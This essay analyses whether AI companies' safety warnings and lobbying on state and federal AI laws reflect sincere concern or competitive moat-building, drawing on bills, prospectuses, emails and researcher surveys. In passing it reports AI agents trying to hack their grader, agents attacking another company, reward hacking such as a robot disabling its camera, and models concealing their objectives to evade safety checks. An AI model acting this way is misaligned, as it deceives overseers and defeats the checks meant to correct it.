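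Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53. In its endorsement, the company pointed out that it and several competitors already published safety frameworks, so the law mainly required them to continue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic brought in every 20 minutes or less at the $30 billion annual revenue rate it had reached by April 2026. The law also does little to keep newcomers out, since a startup would have to train an enormous model before it had any obligations under the law. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence for any of the readings.

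OpenAI's lobbying on the bill is more revealing than its remark that it could accept the result. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety-testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had committed to both, while Meta had refused to sign the European code and xAI had signed only its safety chapter. The change would have eased OpenAI's own burden, but companies without such agreements would still have had to follow the full law. This request came closer to raising rivals' costs than anything OpenAI did on SB 1047, though the costs were small and any competitor could have avoided them by signing.

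New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, a concern that seems at odds with moat-building. One of its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed that version but repeated that they wanted a national standard.

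Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic backed all three in their final form, but none of them lets a state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Pre-emption and political money

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, became the main fight in 2025, when the House of Representatives approved a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to relieve companies of state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Altman told senators in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

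Amodei argued against the freeze in the New York Times. He sympathized with the worry about inconsistent state laws but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead, according to the 2025 article *In 10 years, all bets are off*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

The companies' positions on federal pre-emption of state AI laws fit the moat reading poorly. Complying with fifty sets of state rules is a fixed cost that is hardest on small companies, so a leading company that wanted to burden startups should oppose pre-emption. OpenAI supported it, which suggests that it cared more about its own compliance costs and legal risk than about competitors. Anthropic opposed pre-emption even though it would have saved the company money. The saving would have been modest, because the state laws that looked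 likely to pass mostly required what Anthropic already did.

The two sides then put money into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. By the end of the year it had raised $125 million. It favors a single national standard with light regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards. Meta set up its own funds to fight state AI laws.

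Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI did not contribute as a company, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wants. But he owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in it. These investors probably wouldn't pay to stop state safety laws if they thought the laws protected OpenAI from startups. Anthropic spent $20 million to support more regulation, which equals about six hours of sales at the revenue rate it reached that April. The spending is therefore better evidence that Anthropic favors regulation than of how much it would sacrifice for it.

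### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in June 2026

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can keep on the ground until they pass inspection. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the danger unacceptable.

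Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the policy page released with the essay, gives the thresholds in the table and proposes fines that are based on a company's global revenue and increase with repeated violations. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be $300 million, 300 times the maximum California fine for a violation of SB 53. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its proposed framework.

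The thresholds are fairly lenient toward small companies, because a developer has to meet both the computation test and one of the money tests to be covered. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counted only five to ten American firms building frontier systems. The spending test would also cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing. A moat would most likely hurt fast-growing, mid-sized companies. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and competes with Anthropic to sell to programmers, passed $500 million in annualized revenue in 2025. It would come under the rules as soon as it trained a large enough model of its own.

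Amodei also suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could pay for income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He stands to lose money from both taxes, but the proposal depends on a drop in demand that may not happen, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything now.

OpenAI made its own proposals the same month. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body with the power to slow frontier development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026). The article notes that both companies filed confidentially to go public within the same fortnight, and that a company gives up nothing by calling for international coordination. OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal rules that would strengthen the government's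 Center for AI Standards and Innovation as its main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's apparent obligations are a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. Until those are in place, OpenAI would have to do very little.

### The White House Accord and the leaked bill

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. According to Reuters' December report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

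The accord burdens only very large American companies, and only lightly. Startups and foreign developers have no duties under it, so it can't be much of a moat. It did bring competitors closer to Anthropic's earlier promise to embed evaluators, since Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress, as Reuters reported the same day in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The draft was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack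 or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably not have been enough on its own to justify blocking a model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Both would override much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and both require outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would require the court to consider the harm to a developer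 of blocking its model, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim still credits the draft with better rules on security and on automated AI research.

This looks more like self-protection than moat-building. Cheap audits are affordable for competitors too, and a high bar for blocking models protects every developer. Anthropic had a particular reason to want that protection, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models on short notice in June. The worry about arbitrary officials could still be valid, but this motive makes the draft a poor example of a company asking for rules against its own interest.

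Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as legislation and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the risk thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without pre-emption. He said the company would rewrite the pre-emption language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino at length but isn't persuaded. He thinks the government must be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it later.

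Cimino's explanation accounts for pre-emption better than for the weak audits. In June, Anthropic wanted the government to set standards for evaluators and said a federal law should override state laws only if it was at least that strong. Under that condition, Anthropic should have opposed its own draft.

### The five principles of November

Amodei's essay of 30 November is much stricter. Its five principles apply to companies that train frontier models, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what each would require:

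1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license examine each model. The government can block its release, its internal use or even its training.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly employee-like access to every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
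5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

This time Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could build on. He also wrote that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with him on both points. A company trying to limit its own legal exposure would be unlikely to propose the second. Public pressure probably explains some of the change since October. Stanton also notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and want to regulate AI, so Anthropic may no longer be choosing between some regulation and none.

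Some of these rules would bind Anthropic before anyone else. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has promised not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training. It also moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. In the commentary *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, Taurel (2026) points out that Amodei asked Congress in the same essay to impose the same kind of restraint on all his competitors.

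Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the voluntary wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in the law. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary wait extremely short. He supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of models away once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

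A general limit on the industry's pace, like the fifth principle, favors the leader, as Karpf objected in September. A waiting period that covers only models significantly more capable than existing ones would instead hold back the leader while its competitors kept going. If Anthropic were four months ahead and a competitor could keep using its own, weaker model for research, a 90-day wait would shorten Anthropic's lead by up to three months.

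Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the morning the essay came out. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the proposals to do the company serious damage.

### Open-weight and Chinese competitors

The blocking power would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. The waiting period might also force these developers to hold back a powerful model until the wait was over, because anyone can use a published model to build a better one. These rules would affect Meta and Nvidia, which publish models, more than Anthropic, which keeps its parameters private. OpenAI's interests are mixed, since it released two open-weight models in August 2025.

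Chinese developers might escape the domestic rules. DeepSeek's V3 was the basis for the Chinese model that caused American chip shares to fall in January 2025. Training V3 took about a third of 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so Anthropic's framework would not have covered it. Chinese companies have trained larger models since, but an American regulator would struggle to test a model that a company in Hangzhou posts on the internet. If American customers switched to such models, the rules would do little to protect Anthropic's prices, for the reason Salop and Scheffman gave.

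To deal with China, Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cut off Chinese access to data centers abroad. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei endorsed three bills on chip controls. In 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to consider banning some Chinese models in allied countries, which would remove competitors more directly than Amodei's proposals would.

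Export controls fit the moat-building explanation better than any safety test does. They would restrict Anthropic's Chinese rivals and reduce Nvidia's sales, while costing Anthropic almost nothing and perhaps making chips easier for it to buy. But an executive who sincerely wanted American companies to slow down would also want to stop China from catching up in the meantime. Amodei's request for export controls is therefore little evidence of whether he is sincere or building a moat.

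### Weak rules and interested opponents

A less flattering explanation for much of this record is that companies support weak rules to head off strong ones. OpenAI came to support SB 53 and the final RAISE Act after tougher versions had met resistance. The leaked draft went further, because it would have overridden state laws without letting the Commerce Department tighten the federal standard later. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 expected the industry to push for rules that were too weak, and this pattern looks much like what they feared.

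A company's support for a weak bill is poor evidence of its motives, because it may see the bill as a first step toward strong rules or as a way to avoid them. It helps to check whether the company keeps asking for stronger rules after the weak one passes, and whether its proposals would stop anyone else from going further. Anthropic supported disclosure in 2025, mandatory testing in June 2026 and limits on its own research by November, which is consistent with treating the weak rule as a first step. But its October draft would have blocked most routes to stronger rules. OpenAI looks worse, since it fought the strongest state bill and has consistently wanted federal policy to replace state laws. Its newer proposals for an international body are bolder, but they depend on governments that have not agreed to anything.

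Critics who call the rules a moat also have money at stake. David Sacks said the October draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern about the number is reasonable, because hardware keeps getting cheaper and more than 30 models had already passed that threshold by the middle of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But if the draft kept the money tests from Anthropic's June framework, the threshold would affect only startups that earned or spent a great deal. As investors in startups, Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz would both have reason to fight a rule that raised startups' costs, even if it made AI safer.

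A financial stake doesn't make donors to the campaign against safety laws wrong, any more than it makes Anthropic wrong. But the size of the campaign doesn't show how unfair the laws are, because a donor would spend as much to stop a good rule that cost him $100 million as to stop a bad one that cost the same.

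## Whether the warnings change with the speaker's incentives and audience

A company's position on a bill reflects both its finances and its fears, but the timing and audience of its warnings offer another test of its motives. If AI executives warn of catastrophe for profit, they should start when they have something to sell and stop when they speak in private, and people with nothing to sell should warn less. Alexander thinks the record shows otherwise. He is right that the leaders were afraid before they had money at stake, but he overstates the case when he writes that they gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies and that outside experts are "just as concerned" as company staff.

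### Before the companies existed

Alexander's earliest evidence is a conversation on 27 October 2013, more than seven years before Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He and two friends met the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that builders had to plan for safety from the start or risk losing everything. MIRI (2014) published a transcript and a summary of the disagreements.

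Amodei took the subject seriously but often argued the less worried side. Yudkowsky described an AI that its programmers trust because it has always made people happy. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in smiley faces. According to the summary, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, found this class of failure implausible. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei says that such an AI would need a detailed model of what makes people smile, and that giving it such a brittle goal "just seems weird". He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some disabling mistake about how the world works, so an AI that worked would tend to be safe. Yudkowsky answered that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

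MIRI's summary of the conversation probably makes Amodei look calmer than he was, because it lists only disagreements, and he was disagreeing with Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed people in the field. When Yudkowsky said that an error in how an AI modifies itself could twist its purpose, Amodei replied, "Right, clearly." The conversation is good evidence that he cared about the danger years before he could profit from it. But the positions MIRI recorded for him differ greatly from the warning he gives today.

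Amodei seems to have become more worried after he moved into the industry. In 2016, while he was at Google, he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and three others. The paper described five ways that AI systems could cause accidents. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing its job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its own camera. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026 when they tried to hack their grader. The paper left out scenarios in which superintelligent AI destroys humanity, because Amodei and his co-authors thought these led to speculation. His 2016 warning was therefore narrower than the ones he gives now.

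Alexander has stronger evidence from July 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that his safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which safety would slide as more organizations joined, and he hoped they could all cooperate. He made much the same argument nine years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Karpf objected to that essay on the grounds that a general slowdown favors the leader, but in 2017 OpenAI was well behind Google. A company that is behind can also gain when everyone slows down, so self-interest could explain the proposal in either year, but only for opposite reasons, which makes it simpler to suppose that Amodei believes what he says.

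Sam Altman's early warnings are weaker evidence. In February 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes this in The Obsolete Newsletter. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate the technology. But on 25 May he emailed Elon Musk to propose an AI project of their own, which became OpenAI that December. In June he said that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

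Someone planning a lab that promised to be careful had a reason to spread fear of careless labs. A reader commenting on Lovely's article suspected that Altman had done this, then dropped the subject once talking about safety no longer benefited him. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote, since Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. The blog post and the email were only three months apart, which is consistent with either account.

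### What they said in private

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and both sides have released emails from its early years. In one from May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if somebody was going to build it, he preferred that Google not be first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" for the new lab.

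In January 2016 someone sent Musk a Scott Alexander blog post on the dangers of publishing AI research openly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because an unscrupulous group could use what it published. He thought openness was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruiting. In September 2017, during a fight over who would run OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. He said their goal was to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that Musk's terms could make Musk the dictator. He also asked Altman whether building AI was really his main motivation.

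In these emails the founders write about danger as something they believe in, which is evidence against the idea that they invented it for outsiders. They are also plainly ambitious, and Sutskever's remark about recruiting shows that high-minded principles can attract staff. In 2017 they mainly feared a person controlling AI rather than AI escaping control. Musk and OpenAI each chose emails that helped their side, so these may not be typical. But Musk accuses OpenAI of betraying the mission he funded, and an email in which the founders called the danger a sales pitch would have helped him greatly. His case has relied instead on evidence about money and control.

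Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI. Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei had hired as policy and ethics adviser, showed executives how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. If Hedley's memory of an argument he lost is accurate, the executive who cared most about money saw no commercial use for talk of catastrophe. Brockman and his wife later became major donors to the campaign against state AI laws, which fits this account.

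Two more recent accounts suggest that the fear is stronger in private. Jacob Coxon wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear. Around 2023, an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the concern "in very private settings" with nearly everyone relevant told Lovely that it was usually genuine. Coxon had resigned and was criticizing his former employers, so he had little reason to flatter them. The other source was anonymous and still worked in the industry, so that account deserves less weight.

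The most useful private evidence about the commercial value of fear may be a 2014 dinner described in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites. Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with several Facebook researchers to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Zuckerberg worked in the industry, did not expect outsiders to hear him, and thought the warnings were bad for business.

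### When the money arrived

If warnings attract investors, executives should warn most when they need capital. Altman and Amodei did roughly the reverse in 2024:

| Period | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity | Doubted some disaster scenarios, then wrote about AI accidents |
| 2023 | Signed a statement on extinction risk in May, but said in November that he didn't think we would all go extinct | Signed the same statement |
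| 2024 | Wrote an essay that mentioned job changes as the only specific downside | Wrote a 14,000-word essay on how good AI could be |
| 2026 | Backed Amodei's call to slow down | Warned that AI agents could take over the internet |

Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. He published it nine days before OpenAI announced in October 2024 that it had raised $6.6 billion. Amodei wrote his optimistic essay that month, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and regulators pressured both men as their companies grew, and that the fear of regulation probably mattered most.

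Both men became more alarmed again in 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares. The hype reading could explain this if warnings had become good marketing by then, but AI had also become much more capable, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Their renewed alarm has too many possible causes to be strong evidence, but the quiet period is harder for the hype reading to explain.

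In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company to have said explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos had called that fear overhyped, and Jensen Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven. All of them stood to gain from excitement about AI.

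Perhaps warnings benefit only young companies that sell only AI, because new laws could damage a conglomerate's other businesses. That would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic warn while Amazon and Meta reassure. But people who expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse, are also more likely to found an AI company than to run another kind of business, so the same split would appear if everyone were sincere.

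### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. The company devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks, about 28%, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages, at most about 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people within the company shared this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Many of the 93 pages, however, cover unrelated risks involving key staff, a few large customers, scarce computing power, local opposition to data centers and a legal fight with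 the Pentagon. OpenAI's prospectus would be a better comparison than SpaceX's, because SpaceX launches rockets as well as building AI.

A prospectus warning that a company's product might end the world is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears, because securities law comes close to requiring it. A company that offers shares to the American public must describe the main factors that make the investment risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive anyone. They can recover roughly the fall in the share price below what they paid, unless the company shows that something else caused the fall. If a company sold 100 million shares at $100 and the price dropped to $60, its liability could reach $4 billion.

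Listing too many risks exposes a company to far less legal risk than leaving one out. Investors can't sue because a disaster didn't happen, and judges often dismiss complaints about optimistic forecasts if the company printed specific warnings beside them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has tried to discourage padding by requiring a short summary when the list of risks exceeds 15 pages, but this is a weak deterrent. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

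Anthropic had a further reason to mention extinction in its prospectus. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. If the prospectus had omitted the risk, shareholders who lost money could have quoted him in court. A careful lawyer would therefore have included the warning whether or not Amodei meant it, so it is almost no evidence of what he believes. It does show that Anthropic isn't frightening the public while assuring investors in writing that there is nothing to fear. Executives also meet large investors privately before an offering, and what they stressed there would be a better test.

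The more specific disclosures are probably better evidence. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also said that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Lawyers like to include such statements too, but Anthropic attracts business customers by emphasizing safety. Telling them that it may get worse at checking its models therefore hurts it more than a general warning about risks to humanity, which applies equally to its competitors.

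### Researchers with less to gain

Alexander's main evidence about people outside the companies is a 2024 survey by AI Impacts. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the paper on the survey, describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues, and Alexander says most were academics with no company affiliation. He says more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

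Grace has explained her method in most detail for the 2023 survey, which she says was very similar to the 2024 one. She writes in *FAQ* that her team contacted everyone they could find who had published at six leading venues. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and the team paid people to respond. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses responded, or 15%. The 2024 rate looks lower. Grace mentions contacting tens of thousands of people that year, and if that means at least 20,000, fewer than 8% replied.

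Each respondent in 2023 was randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, the second how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the third how likely it was to happen within 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. The first two are inconsistent, since losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction and shouldn't be more likely than all the ways together. Grace concedes that experts' predictions are unreliable and change with the wording. She also can't tell how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

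The share of alarmed researchers also depends on the wording. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Alexander's "over half" for 2024 is only slightly above that range. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. In a separate study, one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means a tiny number would probably enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

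Worried researchers may also have been more willing to reply. If they were twice as likely to answer as others, a result of 50% would mean that only 33% of all researchers were worried. If they were three times as likely, the true figure would be 25%. When AI Impacts cross-posted the 2023 results to a forum, one commenter thought a threefold effect was implausibly large because the invitation described a survey about AI progress. A better check, from Grace, is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%, and such people are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

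In 2023, industry and university researchers both gave medians of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's claim that company staff are no more worried than anyone else. The support is weak because "at least 5%" could hide a real gap between the groups. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a gap in its interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would cause explosive growth. Company staff may know more about how fast AI is improving, or they may be more inclined to believe in their own product. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and they concerned the pace of progress more than the chance of extinction.

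A newer survey found even more concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article came out in November, two months after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so the respondents may have been reacting partly to the warnings that their answers seem to confirm.

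People who have left the companies give much higher numbers than the typical respondent. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, later put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at 50%. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, says about 80%. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before moving to the British government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that we all die at about 50%.

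So Amodei, at 10% to 25%, is more worried than the typical researcher, as the hype reading predicts, but less worried than many former insiders who no longer have a product to sell. Alexander's "just as concerned" obscures these differences. The former insiders aren't a fair sample either, since people often leave because they are worried, and journalists look for those with the most alarming views.

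### The three godfathers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Alexander uses them as a small natural comparison. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began warning the public the same year. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

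This is the opposite of what the hype reading predicts, but Hinton's and LeCun's records complicate it. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he left Google, where he had worked for a decade. LeCun was already on the unworried side in 2014, when Zuckerberg brought him and other Facebook researchers to the dinner with Musk. That was long before he had his own company, though his interests at Facebook may have influenced him too. His new company is betting on a different kind of AI from the chatbots that frighten Hinton, so he is promoting his own approach when he calls those systems limited. That doesn't make him wrong, and three people are too few to establish a pattern.

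Bengio's reasons can be checked without knowing his motives. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than people behave as its developers intend, and that anyone who says not to worry should have strong evidence. He has debated this many times with LeCun, a friend. Bengio also admits that before ChatGPT he thought AI with its abilities was decades away. Changing his mind reflected badly on his forecasts and on the technology that had made him famous. He now gains something from concern about the danger, because since 2025 he has led a nonprofit that raises money to build safer AI, but he was already giving warnings before then.

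### Shared sources and convenient beliefs

Many of these people learned from each other. In his 2015 posts on machine intelligence, Altman thanked Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser for reading drafts. All three had been at the 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky, where Muehlhauser said he was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the book Altman later recommended to his readers. Steinhardt, who was also there, and Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI on mathematics, co-wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. Alexander, whose blog post reached Musk's inbox, belonged to the same circle.

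The warnings from Amodei, Altman, Musk and Christiano should not count as four independent pieces of evidence of the danger, since the same few arguments may have convinced all four. This explains less well the concern of researchers in Grace's survey who had barely thought about the subject, though by 2023 they had almost certainly heard about it. Hinton and Bengio came from another field and changed their minds after seeing what the new models could do. Bengio cites the safety literature, so his view isn't entirely independent of those arguments, but it also came from his own surprise at ChatGPT.

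Sincere people can also believe what suits them. Bengio thinks this happens inside AI companies, where the future is so uncertain that a group of developers can easily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time. This wishful thinking would make them underestimate the danger. Believing in the danger is awkward for the head of an AI company because it makes the job hard to justify.

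A founder who fears AI can justify building it by adding two beliefs: that nobody can stop the technology, and that a careful company should therefore build it before a careless one does. Altman's May 2015 email to Musk contains both. These beliefs turn a reason to stay away from AI into a reason to start a company, so they deserve more suspicion than the fear itself. Agreement about the danger from researchers without companies doesn't confirm these beliefs. In September 2026 Amodei gave up part of this position when he argued that companies and governments could slow AI down, but he still holds that Anthropic should be one of the companies building it.

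## What companies and staff have given up

Amodei justifies running an AI company by arguing that careful people should build the technology. Anyone can claim to be careful, so it helps to look at what he, his competitors and their staff have given up for safety. Sacrifices that an insincere person would have avoided are costly signals of sincerity.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner sorted costly signals into four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They mainly advised governments on making promises about AI believable, but one of their three case studies covers companies that build language models.

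| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking a public promise | Promising publicly to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterward | Building a facility for testing models |
| Installment costs | Little by little, for as long as the commitment lasts | Letting outsiders verify a company's systems year after year |
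| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning the money back | Making models easier to interpret, which may also improve the product |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. That definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs less well, because money spent on a testing facility is gone whether or not the company keeps its word. Sunk costs are convincing because a company with no interest in testing would probably not have built the facility. Reducible costs are the least convincing, because a company that expects to earn the money back might spend it without caring about safety.

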